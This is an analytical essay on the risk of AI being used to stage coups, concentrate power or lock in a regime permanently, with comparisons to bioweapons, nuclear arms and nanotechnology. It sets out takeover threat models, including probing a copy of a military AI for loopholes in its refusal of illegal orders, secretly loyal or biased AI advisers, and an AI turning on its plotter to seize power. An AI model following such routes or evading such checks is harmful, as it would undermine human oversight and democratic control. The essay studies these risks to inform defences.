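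Other considerations lower them. A plotter inside a company can't use all of its computers without somebody asking why. If he diverted 1% of a workforce equivalent to 5 million people, he would have the equivalent of 50,000 people. The diminishing returns and physical delays that slow other research would apply here too. So the calculation makes it plausible that a few people could command a workforce as large as a major government department. That is worrying, but it doesn't show that they could overpower a country.

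### Taking over without a coup

Hadshar's profile adds two slower routes to power, the first of which is through wealth. Democratic governments represent their citizens partly because the law obliges them to, and partly out of self-interest, because healthy and contented people work harder and pay more tax. If AI did most of the work and AI companies paid most of the tax, governments would have less reason to care what voters wanted. 80,000 Hours also considers a second route, in which one country or company could outgrow all the others.

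Suppose, using invented growth rates, that a country starts with a quarter of the world's output and grows by 30% a year while the rest of the world grows by 3%. It would produce more than half of world output after about five years and 99% after about 25. If it grew by 10% a year instead, it would need 17 years to reach half and 87 to reach 99%. This assumes that no other country copies, buys or steals the technology in that time, which is hard to believe over 25 years and almost impossible over 87. A share somewhat above half seems much more achievable, and might give a country enough influence to dictate terms to the others.

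The second slow route is what Hadshar calls epistemic interference, in which people lose the ability to see what is happening and organise against it. AI companies and governments may keep their most important work secret. Events may move too fast for anyone without the best AI to follow. People may come to rely on AI advisers that favour the companies that built them, whether or not anyone intended this. And someone with superior AI could lobby every member of a legislature with arguments and offers of help tailored to each.

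Hadshar imagines an American company, Apex, that wins three of the nine seats on a council overseeing all the country's AI. The council's advisers run on Apex's models. When the president wants to block a merger that would benefit Apex, the advisers forecast economic collapse and a Chinese victory, and he gives up. By 2035 the executives could seize the council outright, but they don't need to. No one in this story uses force, and it's hard to say at which point a citizen or judge should have intervened.

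80,000 Hours acknowledges that this is the least studied of its mechanisms and some items on the list may turn out not to be problems. The persuasion experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues give some reason for concern, although most of the effect on opinions didn't last. Companies also compete for users, and a rival or newspaper could become famous by showing that a popular chatbot was lying for its owner.

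Amodei worries about both governments and companies. In passages of *The Adolescence of Technology* that appear in Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026), he describes China as an autocracy with "a high-tech surveillance state" and the country most likely to overtake the United States in AI. He names AI companies, which own large data centres and train the most advanced models, as the next tier of risk, and admits that this is awkward to say as the head of one. In his later essay, he compares them to the East India Company, a business that acquired many of the powers of a state, and doubts that society can safely entrust AI entirely to either governments or companies.

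UIC Law Library's *Navigating the Anthropic CEO's Technological Adolescence* finds his self-criticism insufficient because he treats the commercial race as inevitable, when leaders like him choose to take part in it. The objection has some merit. If a few AI companies end up with power, it will be partly because they kept building more powerful systems while warning about them. But his warning could still be right, and it is more credible because it counts against his own company.

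### Would several developers keep each other in check?

Power might stay distributed because no developer gets far enough ahead. In 2026 a few companies made the best publicly available models, and the lead changed hands repeatedly. Older trends also support this possibility. Davidson and colleagues report that the computing power needed to reach a given level of performance was falling about threefold a year, so less wealthy groups could often match the most advanced models after a year or two. Four groups developed the most expensive models from 2000 to 2020, and more than twenty did after that.

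They reply that small gaps could become large ones once AI automates AI research. Davidson estimates a 40% chance that software improvements alone would produce three years' worth of progress in the first four months after this automation. A company four months behind could then briefly face a rival whose models were as far ahead of its own as ChatGPT was of GPT-2, a 2019 model that struggled to stay on topic for more than a few paragraphs. This is one researcher's estimate, and it implies a 60% chance of slower progress, in which case close competitors would probably stay close.

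Public rankings may also understate the gap, because companies use models internally for months before they release them. OpenAI demonstrated its o3 model in December 2024 and still hadn't released it when *AI-Enabled Coups* came out the following April. A gap of a few months mattered little then, but it would matter a great deal if progress became as fast as Davidson thinks possible.

Competition between companies is a good defence against an executive who needs a large lead over rivals to seize power. It does much less to stop a president whose robots obey him, since he can buy them from five competing suppliers and still give the orders himself. The number of AI companies is also a poor guide to how many people inside each one can use its best model.

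### Would the machines refuse?

A more direct solution is to build AI that won't take part in a coup. On a podcast from the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on large-scale risks from technology, Davidson proposed giving work to AI systems that follow the law and the organisation's rules, and that report suspicious activity to several powerful people. If developers deploy these systems before progress becomes very fast, they could help maintain a balance of power.

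This could make democracies safer than they are now. Human soldiers have fired on crowds many times, often because they feared what would happen to them or their families if they refused, and such threats would not work on a robot. If the model running the 50,000 drones reliably refuses illegal orders, the plotter also loses his whole force at once.

But it is hard to specify which orders are illegal. In a constitutional crisis, the president and the supreme court may each claim that the law is on their side. A machine may know only what its commanders tell it about recent events, and they can lie. Davidson and colleagues consider several ways of settling doubtful cases and find a danger in each:

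- If AI follows the intentions of whoever wrote its rules, the authors gain enormous power.
- If it defers to a committee, the committee could stage a coup.
- If it relies on its own reading of the text, someone may find a loophole that no human officer would take seriously.

Loopholes are especially worrying because a plotter with his own copy of the military's AI could privately try thousands of arguments on it until one worked, then use that argument on the AI the military is using. Nobody can rehearse persuading a human general that way. Davidson and colleagues suggest that developers should search for such weaknesses first, with a very large number of test cases, including absurd ones.

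As with surveillance, a leader can get round the law by changing it. If he fills the courts with his supporters and passes an act that postpones the next election, a strictly law-abiding AI might help at every step, whereas some human officials would resign.

### Would courts, armies and rivals react in time?

According to 80,000 Hours, one of the main reasons power might stay distributed is that people who have it now will try hard to keep it. Legislators, judges, generals, newspaper owners and rival executives all stand to lose from a takeover. Many of the preparations would also be hard to hide. Replacing an army with robots takes years of budgets and contracts, and a company that dismisses most of its researchers creates hundreds of former employees who could talk about what they saw.

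The main reason to doubt that legislatures and courts would act soon enough is that AI could advance faster than they usually act. Antitrust cases often last for years, and Amodei notes that AI could go from an amusing toy to something like a country of geniuses in the several years Congress can take to act. Legislatures and courts can act within days in an emergency if their members agree that it is one. But they would have to recognise the danger early, while the people who could refuse to help seize power still had jobs.

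Plotters also have to trust their own AI. If researchers can't reliably control the goals of advanced AI, a plotter who relies on it alone is taking a serious risk, because it might act against him. He can't easily ask other people to check it, since most of them would oppose his plan. This might deter a cautious plotter, but a reckless one could go ahead anyway, and the AI might help him at first and then take power for itself.

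### Keeping people's consent necessary

Many of the countermeasures in *AI-Enabled Coups* are meant to make a would-be ruler depend on other people again. In the army, junior officers could each command a small group of autonomous weapons, so a general would have to persuade many officers before using a large force. Alternatively, large operations could require several people's approval, and a court could veto unlawful orders. Either arrangement slows the army down, which commanders will dislike most when a war seems close.

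Davidson and colleagues also want armies to buy autonomous weapons from several suppliers, so that no single supplier could betray them with enough force to stage a coup. This works only if the suppliers don't all use the same company's AI to design their products. As a last resort, each weapon should have a simple remote off-switch that doesn't depend on the AI behaving as its developers expect. (Whoever controls the switches would then need watching too.)

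They tentatively suggest forbidding AI weapons to fire on a country's own citizens. Amodei goes further and proposes banning all domestic use of fully autonomous weapons, including by the police. This ban is probably among the easiest of these rules to enforce, because anyone can see an armed robot in the street, whereas it takes an expert to tell whether a robot would obey an illegal order. Amodei also proposes that anyone facing legal or regulatory action by the government should have access to AI at least as capable as the government's.

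Inside AI companies, the priority is to stop executives from acting alone. Davidson and colleagues recommend independent audits with access to the models, training data and code, and security measures that constrain the chief executive as well as outside hackers. Experiments that use a lot of computing power should need approval from more people. Companies should also share their strongest capabilities with several independent groups, such as their boards, auditors and legislators from more than one party. Where that would be dangerous, those groups should at least see records of how the company uses those capabilities. One difficulty is that an AI that refused all work on hidden goals would hinder honest safety researchers, who sometimes need to train a model with a hidden goal to practise finding it.

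When *AI-Enabled Coups* appeared, no law required companies to reveal what their internal models could do. Since then California, New York and Illinois have passed transparency laws, which Amodei supported. The mandatory testing he now proposes covers hacking, biological weapons, loss of control and automated AI research, but not whether a model is secretly loyal to a person. That seems a significant omission, given how much he worries about companies seizing power.

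A determined leader could try to remove any of these protections. Davidson and colleagues answer that he can't remove all of them by himself, and that many people would seize power only if they saw an easy opportunity. Removing a well-known safeguard also warns everyone else. The bigger problem may be that a measure against one group can help another. 80,000 Hours notes that closer government supervision makes it harder for a company to take over but may give officials the access they would need to do it themselves. Publicity about the risk could also give ambitious people ideas or start a race to seize power. Partly for this reason, the 80,000 Hours profile advises most people to keep the risk in mind for now rather than work on it directly.

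## Could the effects be permanent?

Karnofsky's argument gets much of its force from the possibility that misuse of AI could do permanent harm. People might die out, or civilisation might collapse and never recover. Alternatively, people might survive under a regime that nobody could remove. This would be an example of lock-in, where an important feature of the long-term future becomes very hard to change.

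A terrorist group with an engineered pathogen might conceivably cause extinction, but it could not govern any survivors. A head of state or the chief executive of an AI company might be able to impose a lasting regime, but would rarely want to kill everyone. Governments could still cause extinction by fighting a war with weapons that AI helped them invent. Most attacks, including the epidemics in Righetti's central estimate, would cause neither extinction nor a lasting regime.

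### Why does permanence count for so much?

The philosopher Michael Huemer (2020) gives a simple calculation. If humanity lasts another million years, with 8 billion people alive at any time and an average life of 80 years, then 8 billion × 1,000,000 ÷ 80 = 100 trillion people have yet to live. A one-in-a-million chance of extinction therefore means an expected loss of 100 million lives. A 2.5% chance of a disaster that killed half of everyone alive today, but left civilisation able to recover, would mean the same expected loss.

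The same arithmetic applies to lock-in. Suppose a life under tyranny is worth half as much as a life in freedom. A worldwide tyranny that lasted 1,000 years would then be as bad as losing 50 billion lives, and one that lasted a million years would be as bad as losing 50 trillion. If life under the regime were worse than not living at all, lock-in would be worse than extinction. The economist Bryan Caplan suggests that an eternity of totalitarianism might be worse than extinction in "The Totalitarian Threat", his chapter of Bostrom and Cirkovic's *Global Catastrophic Risks* (2008).

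These totals rest on ethical assumptions that many people don't share. One is that future lives matter as much as present ones. If we discount future lives by 1% a year, Huemer's 100 trillion are equivalent to about 10 billion, because those more than a few centuries away count for almost nothing. But that discount rate is hard to defend, since it implies that one death today matters as much as about 21,000 deaths in a thousand years' time.

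It's also controversial whether anything is lost when people never come to exist. Someone who thinks that only actual people matter could regard extinction as the deaths of 8 billion people, which is terrible but doesn't involve trillions. This objection weakens the case against lock-in much less, because the oppressed people would exist. (A permanent regime would also change who meets whom, so most of its subjects would never have been born without it. But even people who see no loss in a happy life that never begins usually think it bad to create a wretched one.)

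The calculation also depends on the factual assumption that humanity would otherwise last a very long time. If civilisation faces a 1% chance of destruction every century whatever we do now, it can expect to last about 10,000 years, and the estimate of future lives falls from 100 trillion to 1 trillion. The calculation lets tiny probabilities of enormous losses determine what to do, an approach Karnofsky himself has criticised in other cases.

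I don't need all of these assumptions to conclude that permanent harm is much worse than temporary harm.

Even the discounted figure of 10 billion lives is more than the number of people alive today. But extinction is the same loss whichever technology causes it, so AI might differ from other technologies in its risk of lock-in.

### Why have tyrannies ended?

Caplan considers whether totalitarian regimes, which try to control every part of life, were short-lived by nature or by luck. Ordinary authoritarian governments demand less of people and have been quite durable. There is little evidence, because there have been few totalitarian regimes and the collapses in the Soviet bloc were so connected that they count as roughly one case.

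Nazi Germany fell only because other countries defeated it. Hitler had no serious opposition at home, and Caplan thinks he would have ruled for life if he had been less aggressive abroad. Stalin and Mao did rule until they died, but their successors relaxed the system. Khrushchev released most of Stalin's slave labourers, and Deng Xiaoping in effect privatised Chinese farming. Communist rule was very secure while Stalin and Mao were starving millions of people to death, so the system's failures alone don't explain these reforms. They came later, when conditions were comparatively good, because the new leaders were unwilling to keep sacrificing lives and wealth.

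Caplan thinks free countries next door were probably the main reason new leaders so often moderated. Senior officials could see that people elsewhere were richer and happier, and they lost faith in their own system. A regime could cut itself off, as North Korea has, but then it would miss out on foreign ideas and fall behind its rivals, perhaps so far that they could easily remove it. With no free countries left, it would escape this dilemma, so Caplan fears a world government more than any technology.

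Caplan gave a 5% chance that a totalitarian world government would emerge within 1,000 years and then last at least another 1,000. His estimate dropped to 0.1% if the number of independent countries didn't fall, and rose to 25% if it fell to one. He doesn't claim these guesses are precise, but they show how much of his worry depends on political unity.

*AGI and Lock-In* (Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman, 2023) adds two reasons why governments have been unstable. New technologies can change people's values, as when the printing press helped Protestantism spread. Coups and revolutions remove rulers.

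Finnveden and colleagues also cite an analysis by Anders Sandberg that found the average dictator would stay in power only four years longer without ageing. This seems to count against Caplan's emphasis on succession, but the figure is presumably low because most dictators lose power before they die of old age. Stalin and Mao had already dealt with their rivals, and for rulers like them, death was the main remaining threat.

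### How could AI make a regime last?

Finnveden and colleagues assume AI that can do every task at least as well and as cheaply as any particular human. They define global value lock-in as the point when all powerful actors hold values from a much smaller set than before and are very unlikely to adopt others for at least millions of years. They argue that such AI would make this technically possible for a wide variety of values, good or bad.

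A regime would first have to store its values without error. Written rules do this badly, because nobody can ask the people who wrote the Bible what they would think about a dilemma created by new technology. A ruler could instead leave behind a mind that answers questions, such as an emulation of his own brain or an AI that had spent a long time discussing difficult cases with him.

Computers can preserve such a mind by keeping several copies and correcting any that disagree with the majority. Suppose there are three copies, and each independently has a 1% chance of failing in a given year. The majority is wrong only if at least two fail in the same year. The probability of that is 3 × 0.01² × 0.99 + 0.01³, or about 0.03%.

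That is still not good enough for a very long-lived regime. If the chance of collapse is the same every year, it must be below about 7 in 10 million for the regime to have an even chance of lasting a million years. The table shows how many copies this would take, assuming the regime repairs damaged copies once a year.

| Copies | Chance that the majority fails in a year | Time until failure is as likely as not |
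|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 69 years |
| 3 | 0.03% | 2,300 years |
| 5 | 0.001% | 70,000 years |
| 7 | 0.00003% | 2 million years |

Extra copies add an enormous amount of time for few resources, but only if they fail independently. If sabotage or a faulty update had a 0.01% chance each year of corrupting every copy at once, the chance of failure would reach 50% after about 7,000 years, however many copies there were.

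Finnveden and colleagues would spread the copies around the world, so that only a global catastrophe or deliberate action could destroy them all. They cite Ord's estimate that natural disasters have about a 1 in 10,000 chance per century of causing extinction or permanent collapse, or about 1 in a million per year. This exceeds the limit of 7 in 10 million. But they expect a society run by AI to be much hardier than ours, since it could use nuclear power to survive years of darkened skies and wouldn't catch diseases.

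The regime would also need AI that carried out the stored values. Researchers can't yet guarantee this, but Finnveden and colleagues think a dominant regime would face a relatively easy version of the problem, because human-level AI would be enough. The regime could also spend heavily on testing its AI and ban any faster or cheaper AI that was less reliable.

Even a loyal AI's values might change as it learned about the world. To prevent this, the regime could regularly reset its AI systems to an earlier, tested state. When a new dilemma arose, it could start several fresh copies of the original mind, describe the situation to each in a different way, and compare their answers. If some argument kept changing their values, the regime could forbid anyone to study it. In the extreme case, it could halt progress in philosophy and technology.

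Finally, the regime would have to suppress its rivals. Finnveden and colleagues suggest that, at the extreme, it could assign an AI to watch each person. In 2022, renting chips with at least roughly the computing power of a human brain cost about $10 an hour. At that price, watching 8 billion people all day would cost about $700 trillion a year, several times the output of the world economy. If the price fell a hundredfold, it would cost $7 trillion, which a wealthy world government could afford. Finnveden and colleagues think much less surveillance would probably be enough, as long as it stopped people from building weapons of mass destruction, creating a rival power or escaping into space.

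Finnveden and colleagues are most confident that a regime could store information and suppress rivals, and somewhat less confident that its AI could stay loyal without drifting. They are especially confident that a regime could stay stable for millions of years on Earth, because it could do so by allowing nothing to change. They think it more likely than not that stability could last a trillion years if no alien civilisation interferes.

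Some of their methods would also be hard to undo. Formation Research, a group that studies lock-in, suggests that people might end such a regime by adding random errors to the AI or forcing it to restart. Both would require access to the AI, which the regime would guard closely. Restarting might even help the regime, since resetting an AI to its original state is one way to stop its values from drifting.

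### What if the AI isn't loyal, or the regime has rivals?

All of this is about what would be feasible, and Finnveden and colleagues discuss only briefly whether anyone would do it. They also assume that people can align AI with their goals, and that one institution already has uncontested military and economic dominance.

A permanent dictatorship requires researchers to solve alignment and the wrong person to benefit, because a dictator can't use AI to preserve his rule if no one can align it. This isn't very reassuring, since Finnveden and colleagues think the likely alternative is a world ruled by misaligned AI, though that would be loss of control rather than misuse.

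The assumption of dominance is harder to justify. Karnofsky discusses it in *Weak point in “most important century”* (2021), which he wrote to defend a series of essays on why this century might be the most important in history. He names lock-in as one of the series' weakest points. He thinks that advanced technology could remove many of the things that have made societies change, including ageing, the replacement of one generation by the next, natural disasters and governments' inability to see everything that goes on. But he doubts that it would end competition between societies, since a government with complete control at home could still lose a war.

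Karnofsky gives three reasons why competition might end anyway:

- The first country to develop AI that automates science could use its lead to consolidate power.
- The major powers could agree to divide up space and leave each other alone.
- Settlements in space might turn out to be much easier to defend than to attack.

Only the first of these would clearly put everyone under one ruler. The others could leave some societies free and others permanently unfree, which would be a smaller loss. If competition continued, the future might still be predictable in an unpleasant way, because the most aggressive and hard-working beings would tend to take over. Karnofsky says he is far from confident in his thinking about lock-in, and that most of his case for the importance of this century holds without it. The argument from misuse depends on lock-in more, because without it an AI-assisted tyranny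 would probably end at some point, as earlier ones did, and only extinction or permanent collapse would cause permanent harm.

The economist Robin Hanson is more sceptical. In *MacAskill on Value Lock-In*, published on Overcoming Bias, he reviews *What We Owe the Future*, a 2022 book in which the philosopher William MacAskill warns that AI could permanently lock in humanity's values. Hanson points out that firms, cities and nations can last more or less indefinitely, yet their values often change a great deal, and that software deteriorates even though it doesn't age. He thinks MacAskill's scenario works only if one AI suddenly becomes far more powerful than everyone else, which he doubts will happen. He also fears that a central authority strong enough to prevent lock-in could itself cause it.

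The resets and tests that Finnveden and colleagues propose are a partial answer to Hanson. A company's values change because its staff, customers and competitors change. It can't restore its earlier staff, but a regime could restore an earlier version of its AI. However, software that stays the same often stops working well when everything around it changes. A regime could avoid this by preventing change everywhere, but only if it had no rivals who would overtake it in the meantime. So the AI's stability depends partly on the regime's dominance.

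AI could still help a regime stay in power if it had rivals. In Caplan's account, free neighbours undermine a tyranny mainly by demoralising its officials. Prosperity abroad wouldn't demoralise AI officials, so the regime could trade with and learn from other countries with less risk of producing a reformer like Gorbachev. It would still have to keep up with its rivals militarily.

### How likely is lock-in?

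Some people would probably want to make their values or policies permanent. A dictator might want his ideology to outlive him, and people with better motives might want a permanent ban on terrible weapons or permanent protection for human rights. Finnveden and colleagues suggest that a regime could first make itself stable for a few decades, then use that time to make itself stable for a few centuries, so it wouldn't need to plan for a million years at the start. But they also think it's possible that almost nobody would choose a goal that they themselves couldn't later change.

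Karnofsky also argues, as do Finnveden and colleagues, that lock-in becomes more likely with time, because an open society can always lock itself in later and would then stay that way. If there were a 0.1% chance of lock-in every year, it would probably happen within 700 years. But the yearly chance might fall if open societies learned to protect themselves, and nobody has a good way to estimate it.

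In his later paper *Persistent Path-Dependence*, MacAskill expects the variance in how good the future might be, a measure of how widely the possibilities are spread, to shrink by about a third this century. He attributes most of this to causes other than extinction and AI takeover. Forethought's *The trajectory of the future could soon get set in stone*, his summary of the paper, lists concentrated power among these causes, along with the settlement of space, the first immortal beings and the design of new kinds of beings. He isn't very confident that these things will happen, and many of them involve no misuse. Crooked Timber's *On What we Owe the Future, Part 3* (2022) describes as contentious his underlying claims that society is relatively easy to shape now and that rigidity tends to follow.

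80,000 Hours' *Risks of stable totalitarianism* says a would-be permanent ruler would have to dominate much of the world, then eliminate foreign competition, resistance at home and social change. It calls this "a tall order" and ranks the problem below 80,000 Hours' top priorities. The organization's profile on extreme power concentration, which concerns AI specifically, ranks that problem among the most pressing in the world. The two profiles cover somewhat different outcomes, but the difference in ranking suggests how much the case for worrying depends on AI.

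Suppose, using invented numbers, that there is a 10% chance that someone uses AI to seize a major state, a 10% chance that he then gains control of the world, a 50% chance that he tries to make his rule permanent, and a 50% chance that his AI is reliable enough for this. The chance of lock-in is then 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25%. If lock-in destroyed value equal to 50 trillion lives, as in the earlier example, the expected loss would be 125 billion lives. But a 0.125% chance of extinction from a pathogen would give the same expected loss.

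### Could life under one ruler still be good?

80,000 Hours considers three reasons why permanent rule by a few people might not be a disaster for everyone else. AI could create so much wealth that ordinary people lived better than today's billionaires, if the rulers allowed it. A ruler whose position was completely secure would have less reason to censor or torture people. And the person who won might have good intentions, perhaps having taken power reluctantly to stop a dangerous race.

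80,000 Hours doesn't find these reasons especially compelling. People who are willing to seize power are more likely than most to have other bad traits, and a secure ruler can be cruel out of spite or fanaticism. He would also have no need to keep his promises. If AI did all the work and fighting, his subjects couldn't threaten him with a strike or an uprising, and their comfort would depend entirely on whether he still wanted it.

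Even a kind ruler could do great harm by being wrong about something. 80,000 Hours asks readers to imagine that the moral blind spots of the Romans or the Victorians had become permanent policy. Many Romans thought slavery was normal, and a well-meaning Roman with this technology might have preserved it for ever. Small mistakes could also do great harm if they were permanent. If a benevolent regime made life only 5% worse than it could have been, the loss over a million years would be equivalent to 5 trillion lives on Huemer's figures.

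But some permanent arrangements might be good. Finnveden and colleagues point out that a lasting guarantee of basic rights could prevent worse values from taking over later. They suggest that institutions could resist all changes except those from a few approved sources, such as voting or moral reflection. That would be much safer than locking in one person's opinions, although someone would still have to choose the approved sources.

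### Could other technologies make a regime permanent?

Caplan wrote his chapter long before modern AI, and most of the technologies that worried him came from biology. Brain scans might reveal officials who secretly doubted the regime. New psychiatric drugs might make people docile without making them much less productive. A government could use genetic tests to keep independent-minded people out of the ruling party, or breed loyal citizens. Life extension could keep a dictator in power indefinitely. Caplan thought the main danger to totalitarian regimes came from sceptics inside the party. He expected better surveillance of the public to add little, because these regimes could already keep a nation afraid by jailing a few thousand dissidents a year.

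Other technologies could also help with succession, but they mostly make human followers more reliable, and each leaves gaps. A brain scan needs a trustworthy person to interpret it, breeding loyal citizens takes generations, and a dictator who doesn't age can still fall to a coup. AI could do the followers' work itself. It could also speed up the development of these biological technologies, and a ruler might then have all of them at once.

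None of the biological technologies would do much to help one regime control the world, whereas a large enough lead in AI might. Caplan says in a footnote that modern communications make it highly implausible that the first country with such a breakthrough could keep its monopoly long enough to take control. The history of nuclear weapons partly supports him, since the United States didn't use its early monopoly to rule the world. AI could change this if it compressed decades of progress into months, but that is one of the least certain parts of the argument.

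## How does AI compare with biotechnology, nuclear weapons and other technologies?

Before he ranked AI first in 2016, Karnofsky listed other developments that might change the world as much:

- much better ability to understand and modify the human body or brain
- extremely cheap, clean energy on a large scale
- radically better manufacturing
- social science good enough to design institutions that change how people think and live
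- global catastrophes, particularly pandemics and the worst kinds of climate change
- dramatic shifts in relations between countries
- dramatic shifts in cultural values

He hadn't investigated many of these to his satisfaction, but he doubted that most of them were much more likely than transformative AI over the next 20 years. He thought AI's position was fairly unusual. The field was moving fast and had produced striking results, and a few more breakthroughs might plausibly be enough to make AI transformative. Nobody could name a concrete obstacle, whereas growing meat from stem cells had several known ones, including slow experiments and regulation. He also expected fast progress in AI to speed up almost everything else on the list.

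His remarks about the speed of the field have held up well. In 2016 his examples were programs that labelled photographs, transcribed speech and played Go. Ten years later, language models outscore most virologists on questions about failed experiments. His hope that a few broad methods would achieve a lot also looks right so far, though progress came from a different approach than the one leading laboratories were then pursuing. Ord recalls in *The Precipice Revisited* (2024) that the leading work around 2019 was on game-playing agents. Within five years it had moved to language models trained on human writing.

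Researchers have kept improving AI models without meeting obstacles, but this matters less for misuse. Someone who wants to make a virus with a model still has to do the laboratory work that almost all the beginners in the 2025 trial failed to complete.

Karnofsky made an exception for pandemics, which he thought might well be much more likely than transformative AI within 20 years. He thought the last two items on the list might be too, depending on what counts as dramatic. Covid began less than four years later. It didn't change civilisation as the industrial revolution did, and there is no evidence that anyone released the virus to do harm. Ord says that credible investigations are about evenly split on whether it escaped from a laboratory. If it did, a laboratory mistake may have killed more than 25 million people, which gives some idea of what a deliberate release could do.

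Much of Karnofsky's list, such as cheap energy and new cultural values, has little to do with misuse. Better biology and better manufacturing could produce weapons, and a ruler could misuse a social science that reliably changed how people think, although nobody seems close to having one. Nuclear weapons aren't on the list, presumably because Karnofsky was looking for new developments, but a comparison of misuse has to include them.

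### Nanofactories and mirror bacteria

Karnofsky's example of better manufacturing was atomically precise manufacturing, building large objects out of very small parts with every atom in its intended place. Eric Drexler, who did much of the work on the idea, imagines desktop "nanofactories" that would assemble common materials into whatever a data file described, as a 3D printer does with plastic.

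Open Philanthropy's *Risks from Atomically Precise Manufacturing* (2015) explains that the technology might be dangerous because a nanofactory could make weapons quickly and cheaply, and could also make more nanofactories. Drexler calculated that such a system could double its productive capital in under 10,000 seconds, or less than three hours. At that rate, one factory could become a million in about 56 hours if there were enough materials and energy.

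Open Philanthropy guessed that the most worrying products would include new types of drones and centrifuges for enriching uranium. Cheap centrifuges would weaken the main barrier that has kept small groups from getting nuclear weapons.

It isn't clear that anyone can build a nanofactory. The US National Academy of Sciences reviewed Drexler's calculations in 2006 and found no specific flaw in them, but didn't think they could reliably predict what real systems would do. The Royal Society was dismissive. Of the five specialists Open Philanthropy interviewed, Drexler and Chris Phoenix thought a dangerous version might be possible within a decade, given substantial investment and agreement on how to proceed. The other three expected it to take longer. Nine years later, *A Comprehensive Analysis of the Future of Atomically Precise Manufacturing* (Shvydun, Bristot and Sato, 2024) still described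 the technology as being in its early stages, with uses mostly in specialised fields.

Open Philanthropy's interviewees also thought that sudden progress would be very unlikely to surprise anyone who watched the field closely, unless a government developed the technology in secret. 80,000 Hours' *Risks from atomically precise manufacturing* also predicts warning signs, such as companies forming to pursue it, and suggests that people may be able to deal with the danger then without working on it now. That is a good reason to rank it below AI for now, but a weaker one if AI can do decades of the research in a few years, because the warning would then be much shorter.

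Mirror life is a more recent worry. The molecules of living things have a handedness, like gloves. Natural proteins use left-handed building blocks, and the sugars in natural DNA are right-handed. A mirror bacterium would reverse both. In December 2024, 38 scientists, including some who had worked towards mirror cells, warned in *Science* that such a bacterium might escape many of the body's defences, which work by recognising the shapes of natural molecules. Viruses and other predators that keep ordinary bacteria in check might not recognise it either. It could then infect people, animals and plants, and spread through many ecosystems.

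They thought that nobody would be able to make mirror bacteria for at least a decade, and asked researchers not to try unless compelling evidence showed that it would be safe. Mirror bacteria would kill an attacker's own side too, so they would appeal only to someone who wanted everyone dead, but a few such people have existed.

### Five technologies side by side

The entries in this table are rough judgements, and better evidence could change several of them.

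| | Dangerous form within 20 years? | Worst plausible harm | Permanent? | Who could use it? | Choke points | Use for ruling |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transformative AI | Likely | A world dictatorship, or a weapon from another row | Possibly, through lock-in or extinction | A few states and companies, or anyone if the model is open-weight | Chips and data centres, but few once a model is public | Very high |
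| Engineered pathogens | Very likely | Billions of deaths, conceivably extinction | Only in extreme cases | States and tens of thousands of skilled people | Synthetic DNA, laboratory equipment | Low |
| Nuclear weapons | They exist | Hundreds of millions of deaths or more | Probably not | Nine states | Plutonium and enriched uranium | Some, mainly against foreign enemies |
| Atomically precise manufacturing | Unlikely without AI | Weapons made cheaply in huge numbers | Unclear | States or companies first, then perhaps anyone with a nanofactory | Limits built into the nanofactories | Moderate |
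| Mirror bacteria | Possible | Death of many species, conceivably including humans | Probably | At first, a few advanced laboratories | Research funding, rare skills | None |

Some of the other dangers are more certain than AI. States already have thousands of nuclear warheads, and Righetti estimates that about 89,000 people could engineer a virus without AI's help. AI is rated "likely" because of its progress over the past decade and because governments already use weaker systems for surveillance. Someone who expects AI to stall before it can replace soldiers and officials should lower that rating, although AI could still help people make pathogens.

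It is also not clear that AI could do the most damage. A pathogen or a mirror bacterium might kill everyone. An all-out nuclear war could kill a large share of humanity, but Ord knows of no scientific pathway from current arsenals to extinction, and no solid account of how such a war would permanently end civilisation. He thinks arsenals will probably grow, which may change this. When he spoke in February 2024, the last major nuclear treaty between the United States and Russia was due to expire in two years and couldn't be renewed again.

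The number of people who could use AI is harder to estimate than for the other technologies. Only a few organisations can train the most advanced models, but once a company publishes a model, anyone with the right computers can run it. Nuclear weapons don't spread this way, because someone who copies the design still needs uranium. Biotechnology is in between. Ord notes that people with less skill and simpler laboratories can soon repeat the latest breakthroughs, but they still need cells, reagents and somewhere to work.

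Drexler suggested that manufacturers could reduce the misuse of nanofactories by designing them to make only a limited range of products that excludes weapons. AI developers try something similar when they train a model to refuse dangerous requests. Dangerous uses are harder to exclude from a general-purpose model, though, because the same knowledge can be used for good or harm. Training that enables a model to explain how vaccines work also gives it a good deal of information about viruses.

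AI differs most from the other technologies in the last column, because it might do the work of a ruler's followers, which viruses and bombs cannot do. Nuclear weapons help a regime mainly by deterring foreign invasion. Nanofactories could supply a ruler with drones and cheap sensors, but he would need people or AI to operate them. For someone who thinks that only mass death matters, this column is irrelevant, and the table gives little reason to put AI misuse ahead of pathogens.

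### What do the forecasts measure?

Toby Ord gave the best-known estimates of the risk of existential catastrophe in the next hundred years in his 2020 book *The Precipice*. He defines an existential catastrophe as extinction, a collapse from which civilisation never recovers, or a dystopia that never ends. The table compares some of his estimates with forecasts from the Existential-Risk Persuasion Tournament, which the Forecasting Research Institute ran in 2022. The tournament defined a catastrophe as the death of more than 10% of humanity within five years.

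| | Ord: existential catastrophe within 100 years | Superforecasters: catastrophe by 2100 | Superforecasters: extinction by 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI | 10% | 2.1% | 0.38% |
| Engineered pathogens | 3.3% | 0.8% | 0.01% |
| Nuclear war | 0.1% | 4% | 0.074% |

The ranking depends on both the forecaster and the kind of disaster. AI comes first in two of the columns, but the superforecasters thought nuclear war was almost twice as likely as AI to kill a tenth of humanity. They also thought nuclear war was seven times as likely as engineered pathogens to cause extinction, whereas Ord thought pathogens were 33 times as likely as nuclear war to cause an existential catastrophe.

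Ord warned that each of his figures could easily be three times too high or too low. The risk from AI might therefore be anywhere from about 3% to 30%, and the risk from engineered pandemics from about 1% to 10%. These ranges overlap, so his estimates don't firmly establish that AI is the larger risk.

In his 2024 talk, Ord said that none of the main risk estimates had changed much. He thought climate risk had fallen and nuclear risk had risen, and he saw no clear trend for pandemics or AI. Companies had developed Covid vaccines far faster than experts expected, but governments then spent disappointingly little on preparing for the next pandemic. On AI, he worried about a race between the largest technology companies but was encouraged that governments had begun to take the subject seriously.

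The tournament included 89 superforecasters and 80 experts, and paid them partly for persuading each other. *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* (2023), the institute's summary, reports that few changed their minds. The median expert put the chance of extinction by 2100 from any cause at 6%, and the median superforecaster at 1%. They disagreed most about AI, where AI specialists gave a 12% chance of a catastrophe, nearly six times the superforecasters' figure. People who gave high estimates for AI also tended to give them for pathogens and nuclear weapons. Some of the disagreement therefore probably reflects how dangerous people think the world is in general, which is little help in deciding where AI should rank.

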